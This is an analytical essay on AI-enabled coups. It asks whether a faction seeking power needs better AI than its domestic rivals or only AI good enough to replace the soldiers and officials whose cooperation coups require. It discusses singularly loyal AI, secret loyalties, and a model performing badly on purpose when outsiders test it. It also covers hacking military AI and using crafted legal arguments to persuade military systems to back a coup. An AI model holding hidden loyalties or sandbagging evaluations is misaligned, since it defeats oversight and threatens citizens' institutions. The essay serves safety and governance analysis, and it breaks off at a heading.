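# Coups and Factional Struggles When Rival Factions Have AI: Does a Faction Need a Lead or Only Enough?

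## Coups, rival factions and two measures of AI strength

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside a state, or inside its elite, to take executive power, usually by force or the threat of it. They need soldiers to hold buildings, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep communications running. Advanced AI could do some of that work, which is why researchers who study the risks of AI have started writing about coups. But people who try to seize power usually face other organised groups, such as security services that compete with the army or generals who oppose the president, and several of these groups may command AI at once. A would-be ruler might need better AI than everyone who would resist, or only AI that is good enough to carry out the coup.

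No AI-enabled coup is on record, so anything that past coups suggest about AI is an inference.

### What counts as a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares 14 earlier datasets and offers a widely used definition. It counts a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or "other elites within the state apparatus" to remove the chief executive. The requirement of illegality excludes ordinary political pressure, such as a Thai general's advice to the prime minister in 2008 to step down. "Overt" means that somebody visibly moved to take power. Plots and rumours don't count, in part because governments sometimes invent them as a pretext for repression. The attempt must also target the chief executive, which excludes a revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over poor rations. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power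 for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 fell short of it.

By this count, 227 of the 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, or 49.7 per cent. The share was almost the same through 2023, when the dataset had 491 attempts and 245 successes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (July 2026), a playbook for US policymakers, gives the total as more than 490. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so the exact total is provisional. A broader registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 realised coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54 per cent.

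The one-in-two success rate covers only coups that somebody chose to attempt, and people who can see that they would lose mostly don't try. (The Cline Center lists another 281 coup conspiracies separately, and nobody knows how many plotters gave up unnoticed.) A faction picked at random would presumably succeed less than half the time. Of the 457 attempts in Powell and Thyne's data, 314 took place in Africa and the Americas and only 12 in Europe, so the rate is also a weak guide to the handful of countries that build the most capable AI.

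Powell and Thyne also exclude 52 self-coups, in which a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful powers, because the executive led these efforts rather than being their target. This kind of power grab matters a great deal for AI. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) describes the usual method, in which the leader coercively interferes with another branch of government, or shuts it down, to keep or expand power.

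Estimates of how often self-coups succeed differ widely. Pion-Berlin and colleagues identified 31 self-coups, in which leaders of dictatorships succeeded 18 times out of 21 and presidents of democracies twice out of seven. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 by democratically elected leaders alone since 1945, and more than four in five of those succeeded. The gap probably comes from what each team counts as a self-coup, since Chin and Wright include many cases of election interference and attacks on opposition parties. Because the success rate depends so much on the definition, it is weak evidence of how likely a self-coup is to succeed.

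The two teams agree more on why self-coups fail. Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that self-coups fail without military backing. Chin and Wright find that most failures happen when military and party elites defect, but add that overt military support is not always decisive. Their example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and soldiers tried to enter the National Assembly. Within hours, all 190 legislators present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law.

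### Who the factions are

A faction is a group inside the state or elite that can act together. It can be the head of government and the people around that office, an army command, a presidential guard, an intelligence service, or the leaders of an AI company.

Armies often contain several factions. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them and civilians a small number. Senior officers were the largest group, but middle- and low-ranking soldiers led a substantial share, so a general who plans a coup, or plans to stop one, cannot assume that the lower ranks will follow. Civilians who start a coup also depend on which side the soldiers choose. Powell and Thyne cite the Senegalese prime minister Mamadou Dia, whose attempt in 1962 failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

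General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had commanded Niger's presidential guard, took power from the elected president in 2023. On 29 August 2026 soldiers tried and failed to overthrow him. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), points to the reported role of junior officers and frontline troops, who bore the burden of a worsening war against insurgents and had little say in how the junta fought it. Tchiani's old unit, the presidential guard, retook the air base beside the capital's airport, according to a Senegalese press agency dispatch, allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026). Russian paramilitaries helped the loyalists, as Radio France Internationale reported in allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026).

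Rulers have long used coup-proofing, which means taking measures to make coups less likely to start or succeed. One form is counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps armed forces that are outside the regular military's command and can oppose it, such as a guard force or militarised police. How well counterbalancing works is an empirical question.

AI companies are new among the factions that might stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that senior officials in AI projects or in government could gain exclusive access to superhuman capabilities in areas such as strategic planning and cyber offence. Forethought's newsletter summary, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, names leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. Control of the hardware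 is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

Company leaders who acted alone would fall outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup because they hold no state office, so the historical success rate does not directly apply to them. A company is also not a single actor. Stead and Hobbs note that company leaders have had to rely on boards and senior executives, much as heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials. Employees who run the systems could refuse to help, warn the government or choose their own side.

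### Good enough, or better than the rest

Suppose AI strength could be measured on a single scale. That simplification is harmless for this example, although a real system can be excellent at planning and poor at controlling drones. A faction planning a takeover needs level 10 AI to run the necessary forces and offices, and it has exactly level 10. If nobody opposes the faction, that is enough, whether another agency has AI of level 3 or level 30.

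Now suppose a rival security service has AI of level 12 and wants to stop the takeover. Its systems might detect the preparations early or help its commanders respond faster than the faction can adapt. The takeover may then fail even though the faction's AI can still do every task on the original list.

A faction has sufficient capability if its AI can do the tasks a power grab requires, whatever AI others have. In the example, the threshold is level 10. Relative capability (a lead, or an edge) is how much better or more plentiful a faction's AI is than that of the factions that would oppose it. By that measure, the faction in the example is two levels behind. The definition includes quantity because a thousand copies of a slightly weaker system may get more done than ten copies of a better one.

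The two measures are related. The level of AI that a faction needs is 10 + *r*, where 10 is the level it needs without opposition and *r* is the extra that opposition makes necessary. If there is a rival, *r* depends on the rival's AI, its weapons and its willingness to use them. People who think that sufficient AI is enough are in effect assuming that *r* is small in the cases that matter, while people who think that a lead decides the outcome are assuming that *r* is large and grows with the rival's AI.

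Political theory gives a reason to take *r* seriously. The sociologist Max Weber, whose definition Stead and Hobbs borrow from, described power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Power in this sense is relational. A tank's armour is the same whoever faces it, but the power it gives its crew depends on whether their opponents have anti-tank weapons. Similarly, AI of level 10 could make its owner dominant in one country but only one of several contenders in another.

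A lead isn't necessarily what counts, because resistance has to come from somebody able and willing to resist. A constitutional court has no troops, and an infantry brigade may have plenty of arms but little or no AI. If all of a faction's opponents are weak in these ways, it may already have as large a lead as it could use without having done anything to get one. The remaining uncertainty is whether it has reached 10.

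People can also resist by means other than AI. South Korea's legislators commanded no army, but they prevailed, partly because a president who needs the cooperation of soldiers and party colleagues is vulnerable if they refuse. The summary of *AI-enabled coups* starts from this dependence. Even dictators rely on others today, because military force requires personnel and government action relies on civil servants. If AI replaced enough of those people, refusal would be much less effective. Opponents would then need arms or AI of their own to matter, and whether any such opponents would exist and act varies by country.

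### Three views and four questions

On one view, a faction needs only enough AI to act without other people's cooperation. The need for that cooperation has held plotters back, so a faction that can do without it has removed the main obstacle to a coup, even if another agency has somewhat better systems.

A second view is that the outcome of a takeover attempt depends on who has the lead in AI among domestic rivals. Those rivals will use their own AI to detect and fight a takeover, and a faction with merely adequate AI will lose to one with better AI.

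The third view is that expectations and command matter more than AI. Officers and officials tend to side with whoever they think will win, so a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. An order from the right office may therefore get more soldiers to act than a better AI model could.

Four questions divide these views, and each of them changes something in the example.

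1. Would rivals resist? The security service with level 12 might stay in its barracks, because its chief is afraid, or sympathetic, or waiting to see who wins. Level 10 is then enough after all.

2. Would they combine? Suppose that three services have level 6 each. The faction at 10 is well ahead of every one of them. Whether it is ahead of all three together depends on whether their AI adds up to more when they pool it, and on whether they trust one another enough to do so.

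3. Is their AI their own? The rival's level 12 might run on the servers of a company whose leaders are in the plot, and they could switch it off. It might also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent operator. Two of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose bear on this: AI projects should share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

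4. How large must a lead be? If the faction reaches 13 against the rival's 12, it has an edge, but perhaps not one that wins. A small edge might settle a contest that is over in an hour and count for little if the defenders can hold out for a week. Leads also shrink, so the faction would have to act before its rival caught up.

If rivals would stay out, the first view is right and the other questions hardly arise. If they would resist, but only with AI that the plotters can disable, the first view may still be right, for a different reason. The size of the lead matters most when rivals resist with AI that they control, alone or together. Someone who holds the third view would reply that whether rivals resist depends on who they expect to win and whose orders they accept, and that better AI affects the outcome mainly by changing those two things.

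## The case that sufficient AI is enough

A president who orders soldiers to close the parliament needs them to obey, and one who expects them to refuse will probably never give the order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists the military, the police, other security forces and the government bureaucracy as the organisations whose cooperation an elected leader would need to become a dictator. People outside the government can also withhold their cooperation. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who seized power, met widespread discontent with how they governed, and eventually handed power to a more democratic government.

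The argument that sufficient AI is enough starts from the fact that large undertakings have always needed many people. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone running a project that size has to convince the staff that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce might need no convincing. If it replaced the staff, nobody would be left who could refuse to do the work, even if a rival faction had a better model.

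A human soldier who carries out an illegal order also risks prosecution, and a human official risks a lawsuit or disgrace. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to their principal (the person they act for) and are not deterred by these risks. An AI henchman has a reason to obey the law only when breaking it would get the principal into trouble, and that reason weakens a great deal if the principal is about to control the courts.

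Sufficient AI may still have to be very capable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report for the research organisation Forethought is about AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategic planning, public administration and the control of military systems, and that can run robots that fully replace soldiers. Davidson has since called the one-for-one robot soldier a simplification, because a real automated army would consist of hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment. Officials are presumably easier to replace, since much of their work happens at a computer. The level 10 in the earlier example therefore stands for several thresholds, and a leader might be able to replace tax officials years before being able to replace infantry.

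### How AI could come to obey one person

Capable AI removes the check only if it obeys the plotter. AI systems are singularly loyal when they openly obey one person or small group above the law and the institution. Forethought doesn't treat this as the default in its report. It expects pressure for AI to follow the law and ethical norms, especially in government and the military, where scrutiny would be heavy, but it describes how a leader could get singularly loyal systems anyway.

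The leader starts with lawful authority. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to insist that military AI obey presidential orders. A president could also say that nothing is changing, because today's military AI already follows instructions and leaves it to human operators to check that the instructions are legal. Davidson thinks requiring this obedience would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, which limits the president's control over the military, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

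Next, somebody has to specify what the system should do when an order conflicts with the law. In the report's military scenario, developers train AI-controlled robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. The robots will then sometimes carry out illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup, even if nobody who built them wanted that. The specification is hard to write even for people with good intentions, because they must decide how much legal risk a system should accept and what it should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

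A crisis makes both problems worse. The robots in the scenario go into service amid rising tension with a foreign power, and the rush to deploy them leaves less time to examine whose orders they follow. In civilian government, a leader could similarly use emergency powers during a pandemic, natural disaster or period of political instability to install AI with little oversight. In a separate scenario, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch with minimal legal checks, and officials resign in protest. Their resignations would once have hurt the president, but in this scenario AI is about to fill the posts they leave.

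These scenarios are invented, and a careful military could avoid every mistake in them. But none of the mistakes depends on the leader having better AI than a rival. The leader needs an office, influence over what the state buys and systems that work. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says singular loyalty could be enough without brilliant AI advice on strategy. He thinks the strategy is obvious, because once all the military robots obey you, you can do what you want. He finds it much less clear that a leader with exclusive access to superior AI but no loyal forces could succeed.

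This also explains why Forethought's report sees a serious risk even where several companies have similarly capable AI, although it considers the risk significantly higher with a single leading developer. The report states this in a sentence and doesn't defend it at length. Competition between companies does little to stop a president who buys from all of them and has every system put presidential orders first. It does more against secret loyalties, since a loyalty hidden in one company's AI may be absent from another's. The report also concedes that if everyone had access to the capabilities that help with seizing power, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. I think the two statements are compatible, because equal access to AI is a real obstacle for an outsider who has to beat the state's forces, but much less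 of one for a leader who already commands them.

### The advantage of already holding office

A colonel planning a coup has to win over units under other commanders, or at least keep them out of the way. A president planning a self-coup already commands those units and needs them to keep obeying when the orders become illegal. Human soldiers might refuse at that point, but singularly loyal machines would keep obeying, which is why the argument for sufficient AI is strongest in this case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes people already in political power among those who might turn an automated military to their own ends, alongside foreign enemies and people at the companies that build it.

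Holding office brings other advantages. The head of an AI company who wanted control of the army would have to hide the loyalty of the company's systems, perhaps for years, while auditors and employees tested them. Davidson points out that a president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step. Even opponents with excellent AI cannot install it on the robots, because the government owns them, and an AI system outside the government can analyse and recommend but has no legal authority to act.

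The leader might not need much violence either. Davidson imagines a president who ignores one check after another, sends drones to clear a protest that human soldiers would have left alone, and dismisses or jails the few people who openly refuse. In South Korea in December 2024, machines that put the president's orders first might have kept legislators from meeting.

### If another armed faction acts

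All this assumes that no other armed faction intervenes in time. Forethought's report defends the assumption by noting that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. A plotter would therefore not need to automate the whole military. 80,000 Hours gives more extreme cases from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon.

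The Gabonese coup took place in February 1964, not 1963 as 80,000 Hours says, and it supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. French troops flew in and restored M'Ba within about two days, so the coup did not last the seven days that Powell and Thyne require for success. A force of 150 was enough only until an army fought it. In Niger in August 2026, loyal forces inside the country fought the coup.

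Small successful coups show that plotters need few troops when everyone else stays out, but not how often that happens, because people pick these examples from the successes. 80,000 Hours lists reasons other forces might hold back, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key officers, confusion about what is happening and inertia. All of these concern the people who might resist, and a plotter can't count on them just because the plotter's AI works well.

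Davidson accepts much of this. When his interviewer, Daniel Filan, supposes that two thirds of the military oppose a coup and all know that they agree, Davidson says that the other third can't win. He claims that a minority can succeed when the majority is uncertain or passive. He suggests that control of 10 per cent of an automated force would be enough if the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. That could well happen, since engineers who don't want robots choosing sides may see inaction as the safe setting. But a military that worried about coups could choose a different default.

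Timing might favour the plotter. An opposing commander has to find out what is happening, decide whom to believe and persuade subordinates to move, while the plotter's automated units could begin as soon as the order arrived. If the coup took six hours, a brigade ready on the second day would face a new government already in power. Speed would help the plotter much less against a force already on guard.

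Defenders of the view have a good reply for self-coups, where the people who stand in the leader's way are mostly judges, legislators, election officials and citizens, who command no forces. A supreme court with much better AI than the president could write an excellent ruling, but the ruling has no effect unless someone with armed force enforces it. In the earlier example, *r* would then be close to zero, and level 10 would be enough.

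I think this reply is right for a country that has automated all its armed services under one loyalty, but weaker for a country that has only partly automated them. A partly automated military still has human commanders, who can withhold the backing that a self-coup needs or use force on the legislature's behalf, even if their units have no AI. Filan also raises the possibility that an admiral makes the fleet's robots loyal to the admiral instead of the president. Davidson thinks the people who buy and configure the software would be better placed to do this, but he agrees that somebody in the military could. If that happened, the leader would face an armed rival, and the quality of each side's AI might matter.

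### AI that obeys the law over its superiors

If the danger is AI that obeys a leader unconditionally, one remedy is the law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. These agents would serve their principals loyally but refuse illegal orders, and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The law would impose duties directly on the agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue in Spain's entities without legal personality. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law even when told not to, before giving them any power.

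Scholars discussed building refusal into AI beforehand at a meeting in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters most in government. Officials often have immunity from lawsuits, the state tends to pay when they lose one, and they may hope for a pardon if they commit a crime. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents even less than it deters human officials. Coups are an extreme case of this problem, because plotters who win can usually keep courts from trying them.

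Suppose the remedy works, and a president orders law-following drones to arrest the legislature. The drones will refuse, and so will more capable ones, whether their AI is at level 10 or level 20. When orders are plainly illegal, law-following AI therefore blocks this route entirely rather than raising the level of AI needed to take it.

But leaders who attempt self-coups usually claim some legal basis. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon for the way he had done it. The soldiers outside the National Assembly had to decide that night whether to obey. An AI system in their place could predict how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues find this approach appealing, but they point out that many of the rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court. A leader could also fill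 the courts with loyalists first, so Davidson says the AI should predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. Simply deferring to the judges would also be dangerous, Forethought's report notes, because a court that every military system obeyed could stage a coup itself.

In these grey areas, better AI does help the leader. The report warns that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that persuade military systems to support a coup. Success would then depend on how good the leader's AI is at legal argument and how good the military's AI is at spotting flaws in those arguments. Law-following AI would therefore raise the level of AI a leader needs, and that level would depend on the capability of the military systems the leader was trying to command.

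Getting AI systems to follow the law reliably is probably harder than teaching them the law. According to the workshop report, OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025, while GPT-3.5 earned at most a B in 2022. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training techniques offer no strong guarantee that a system will act on its legal knowledge. The workshop also left open how strictly an AI agent should obey the law and whether it should follow the letter of a law or its purpose. A weapon with overly strict legal checks might not fire on a lawful target, which could endanger the soldiers relying on it. Honest commanders therefore have a reason to want fewer checks, and a would-be dictator can make the same argument.

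Obedience to the law can also go too far. Filan observes that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson agrees that this is a problem and adds that a country can't avoid it by staying neutral, because automating an army builds in some answer about whom it will support in a constitutional crisis.

A determined leader may try to remove the constraint. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but hopes that opportunists will not try to seize power without an easy opportunity. If sufficient AI is enough, the safeguard has to be very broad, because a rule that covers only the newest models would let a leader install an older, unconstrained one that can already do the job. Governments also might not wait for safe systems. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an old prediction that society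 would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe, and notes that it has not come true.

Another of the report's proposals would directly restore the need for human cooperation. Either lower-ranking officers would each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use the weapons only through them, or large groups of weapons would act only when several people approved. A leader would then still have to persuade some people, though far fewer than in an all-human army.

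Refusing to join a coup is also different from stopping one. If a tenth of an automated army were loyal to the president and the rest followed the law, the rest might refuse every illegal order and still stand by while the loyal tenth occupied the capital. Someone with lawful authority would have to order them to intervene, but in a self-coup the lawful commander-in-chief is the person they would need to stop.

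## The case that a lead over domestic rivals decides

Most people who could try to take over a country are not its commander-in-chief. The head of an AI company commands no troops, and a general or intelligence chief commands only part of the state's forces. To seize power, any of them would have to overcome people who have weapons, legal authority and possibly good AI. If those opponents can use their AI to stop the takeover, then AI that is only good enough to carry out an unopposed takeover will fail.

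This view builds on Forethought's concession that, with equal access to AI, "different actors could keep each other in check". The claim is plausible for most of what a plotter might do. If a company hid a secret loyalty in its systems, auditors with equally good AI would have a better chance of finding it. If a faction searched the army's software for flaws, the army could search for the same flaws and fix them. A legislature with the same AI adviser as the president could ask it what the president was likely to try next. Where several developers have similar AI, their systems could also monitor one another in high-stakes settings. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares the general situation to policing, where officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars.

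A takeover always requires a lead only if AI helps people resist about as much as it helps them attack. In the earlier example, a faction needs AI of level 10 + *r*, where *r* is the extra that opposition makes necessary. If *r* equals the rival's level, the faction must be ten levels ahead, so a faction whose AI only equals its rival's will always be ten levels short, however much both improve. If *r* is only half the rival's level, two factions at level 10 are in a stalemate, because the plotter needs level 15. But once both reach level 20, the plotter needs exactly 20, so equal AI is enough.

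One way AI could create an asymmetric advantage, according to Stead and Hobbs, is by favouring aggressors enough for them to overcome defenders and seize power. An attacker can choose when to strike and may need only one unfixed flaw, but defenders own the systems and can start fixing them years earlier. Nobody knows which effect will be larger, and the answer probably differs between hacking, persuasion and combat.

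### How a gap opens between developers

As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought expected the number of frontier developers to shrink further, partly because of cost. It cited estimates that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027 and that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Frontier AI also looks somewhat like a natural monopoly, because a system is very expensive to build but cheap to provide to each additional customer.

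AI that can do AI research would help to build its own successor, which would do the research better still, so the first of the remaining developers to have such AI might pull far ahead of the others. It could then try to make a temporary lead last by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them. Buying up chips might work well in a market with few suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

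A government could also create the gap by merging frontier development into one national project. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Supporters of centralisation hope it would keep powerful systems away from terrorists and rival states, and it might reduce racing between companies. But Forethought thinks it could give the project a lead of many years over anyone else. A merger would eliminate the competitors that remain when one company pulls ahead, and a suspicious legislature or armed service could no longer turn to them for AI. With no competition for customers, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems.

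A developer's lead does not automatically give any faction a lead. If the leading company sold its best model to the army, the courts and the opposition on the same day, they would all have equally good AI. Forethought doubts that this will happen, because it expects developers to withhold military research and advanced hacking capabilities for safety reasons, and to release less dangerous ones late. Companies were already using models internally for months before releasing them. Three companies could therefore have equally good models while the insiders at each were months ahead of an army that bought released products. Only the insiders at the other two companies would have AI as good as that of the insiders at the first, and they could raise the alarm but have no troops and no power of arrest.

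### How a gap opens inside a developer

Exclusive access means that only a few people, such as a company's executives or the officials who run a national project, can use strong AI capabilities. In 2025, by contrast, many employees at AI companies could use the newest models with few safety restrictions. Forethought gives several reasons to think this will change.

Safety rules meant to prevent misuse are one way that access to dangerous AI could end up limited to very few people. As models become more dangerous, companies have good reason to let fewer people use them, including their own staff. A chief executive could ask to be exempt from the restrictions and from monitoring, arguing that they slow down work or create legal liability. Heads of state and military leaders could demand access for national security. Employees would find these requests hard to block.

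Executives also influence who gets computing power, which may matter more than it used to. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought newsletter, November 2026) discusses the computing power a trained model uses while working on a task. Early reasoning models seem to have stopped improving once they used more per task than they had in training, but some recent models keep improving well beyond that point. Tillman believes developers began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easier where a system can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or cyber tasks.

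Tillman writes about AI progress and races between companies, not coups. But if he is right, two people with the same model could have very different capabilities. An executive who could use 10,000 times as much computing power on a problem as an auditor could might find a weakness that the auditor's copy would miss. Sharing the model would then close only part of the gap. Tillman also argues that this kind of scaling makes it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities by testing, so a board or government might not know how large the gap was.

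The largest change would come from replacing AI researchers with AI. Researchers now need access to powerful models to do their jobs, which means many people know what the models can do. If AI did the research, perhaps only senior leaders would have that access. They could build better models without involving anyone else, and in April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. A model secretly loyal to those leaders could even perform badly on purpose when outsiders tested it.

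Exclusive access to advanced AI opens some routes to power that would probably be closed if rivals had equally good AI. Forethought describes a small group that uses cyber capabilities far beyond anyone else's to take control of military AI. The group would probably have to break into many systems at once, and a large lead could make those systems more alike. If one developer's AI were far better than any other at military research, it might design most of the army's equipment, and hurried designers might reuse the same software throughout. A company with a near monopoly on advanced AI might also build weapons in secret. Private armies have always been slow and conspicuous to build because they need so many people, but such a company might design and manufacture its weapons with almost none.

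A plotter can take either route without obedient soldiers or an office with the authority to give orders, so a lead matters most to plotters who have neither.

### How a few months become a large gap

In June 2026 Cotra judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years. She argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a three-month lead could become a much larger advantage in capability than it is now, because each month would contain more progress. She thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human AI researchers will soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

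Other institutions might then have no adequate defence against that company's AI except the AI itself. Cotra sees two ways this could go wrong. The police and armed forces might come to rely on AI that the company had trained to obey its chief executive, or the company might keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives figures for roughly estimating how much a lead is worth. In early 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year, and Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after training were worth another factor of three. Multiplied together, these are equivalent to about 40 times more computing power each year. At that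 rate, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much computing power.

Suppose AI made the two software factors improve ten times as fast, while companies could add chips only at the old rate. A three-month lead would then contain two and a half years of software progress at the old pace:

9^2.5 × 4.5^0.25 ≈ 350

For comparison, the paper puts the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-2, a barely coherent 2019 model, to GPT-4 in 2023 at around ten million-fold on the same kind of measure. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.5 is about 6 per cent of that improvement, and a factor of 350 is more than a third. If AI only doubled the speed of software progress, the three-month lead would amount to a factor of 4.4, or about 9 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the speed of software progress, though these figures don't measure how much political or military power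 a lead would bring.

Cotra says her conclusion depends heavily on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The tenfold figure in the calculation is an assumption, chosen to match the paper's broader forecast that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. That forecast is based on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and the paper estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Overall research effort would therefore start to grow much faster once the AI total rivals the human one.

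The paper predicts that this acceleration will be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and anything that researchers can simulate would speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments would speed up less. A faction with a lead might therefore gain an advantage in hacking well before it gained one in weapons, which take time to build and test. In the meantime, a rival agency with weaker AI but plenty of working equipment could still be dangerous to it.

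If technology advanced ten times as fast, human institutions would hardly speed up, so a six-month investigation of an AI company would span as much technological progress as a five-year investigation does now. The government could have good laws, honest investigators and more soldiers than anyone and still act too late. This is perhaps the best reason to think that a small lead could matter inside a country where the state is much stronger than any company.

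But a lead in capability can shrink again. If the second company reaches the same point three months later and progress has slowed by then, it will largely catch up. The leader would have to use its advantage while it lasted, and estimating how long that might be requires measuring the gaps between developers as well as theory.

### Why a company might still lose to its government

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent.

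Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The figures combine the writer's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The outcome is much larger than a coup in one country, so the 8 per cent figure does not estimate the chance that a company overthrows its government.

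The company routes get a fairly low probability mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This supports the idea that domestic rivals matter, since a company with AI good enough to run a country might still fail because somebody stronger intervened. But it counts against the idea that a lead in AI decides the outcome, because the government could use courts, police and an army against a company with better AI.

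In Cotra's scenario, that obstacle fails. The government might not see the danger if the company concealed its best systems, and it might be unable to respond if the gap opened within weeks. Slower progress would give officials time to inspect the company, regulate it or take it over. A reader, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation, with the executive branch controlling many details of what the AI is trained to do, is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The president would then hold the lead instead of the company.

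That fits the rest of the estimates. According to nonplus, most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which is a lead over foreign rivals. The other is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. The company would bring the better AI, and the head of government would bring legal authority and the armed forces. The company would also no longer have to overcome opposition from the head of government.

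### A leader who can order rivals to stand down

The obvious objection is singular loyalty. If all military AI puts the president's orders first, the president can tell every other armed service to stand down, and it makes no difference that those services have slightly better planning software.

AI can also increase a leader's power over everyone else when all sides have equal AI. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a president watch more people and prosecute more opponents, while a legislature with the same AI would have no police force that could use it. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained every earlier expansion of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations.

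People who think a lead is decisive can reply that an order to stand down works only if the recipients obey it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president in conflict with the legislature shares exclusive access to the most advanced cyber capabilities with a few senior officials. He uses them to hack the military's AI, disables part of it and imposes martial law with the rest. The lead matters because the systems would presumably have refused an illegal order; if they were going to obey him, he would have had no reason to hack them.

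The second reply is that a lead could help a president get obedient forces. A president with exclusive access to a very capable AI adviser could ask it how to persuade the military to adopt loyal systems, and whether the systems already in service were loyal enough to support a coup. Legislators with the same adviser could ask the same questions and object before the systems went into use. This reply is weaker, because legislators who understand exactly what a president is doing may still lack the votes to stop it.

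So the objection refutes the claim that every takeover needs a lead. A president whose forces will obey illegal orders can do without one, but a president who expects refusal might need a large lead. A general might also need a large lead, because the other commanders have no duty to follow a colleague who is trying to depose the president.

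## The case that expectations and command matter more than AI

Officers sometimes follow a colleague they have no duty to follow. On the third view, they do so because they expect the colleague to win or are used to obeying orders from the colleague's office. The research behind this view is older than useful AI. Much of it goes back to *Seizing Power* (2014), in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why some coups succeed and others fail.

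### Battles, elections and coordination games

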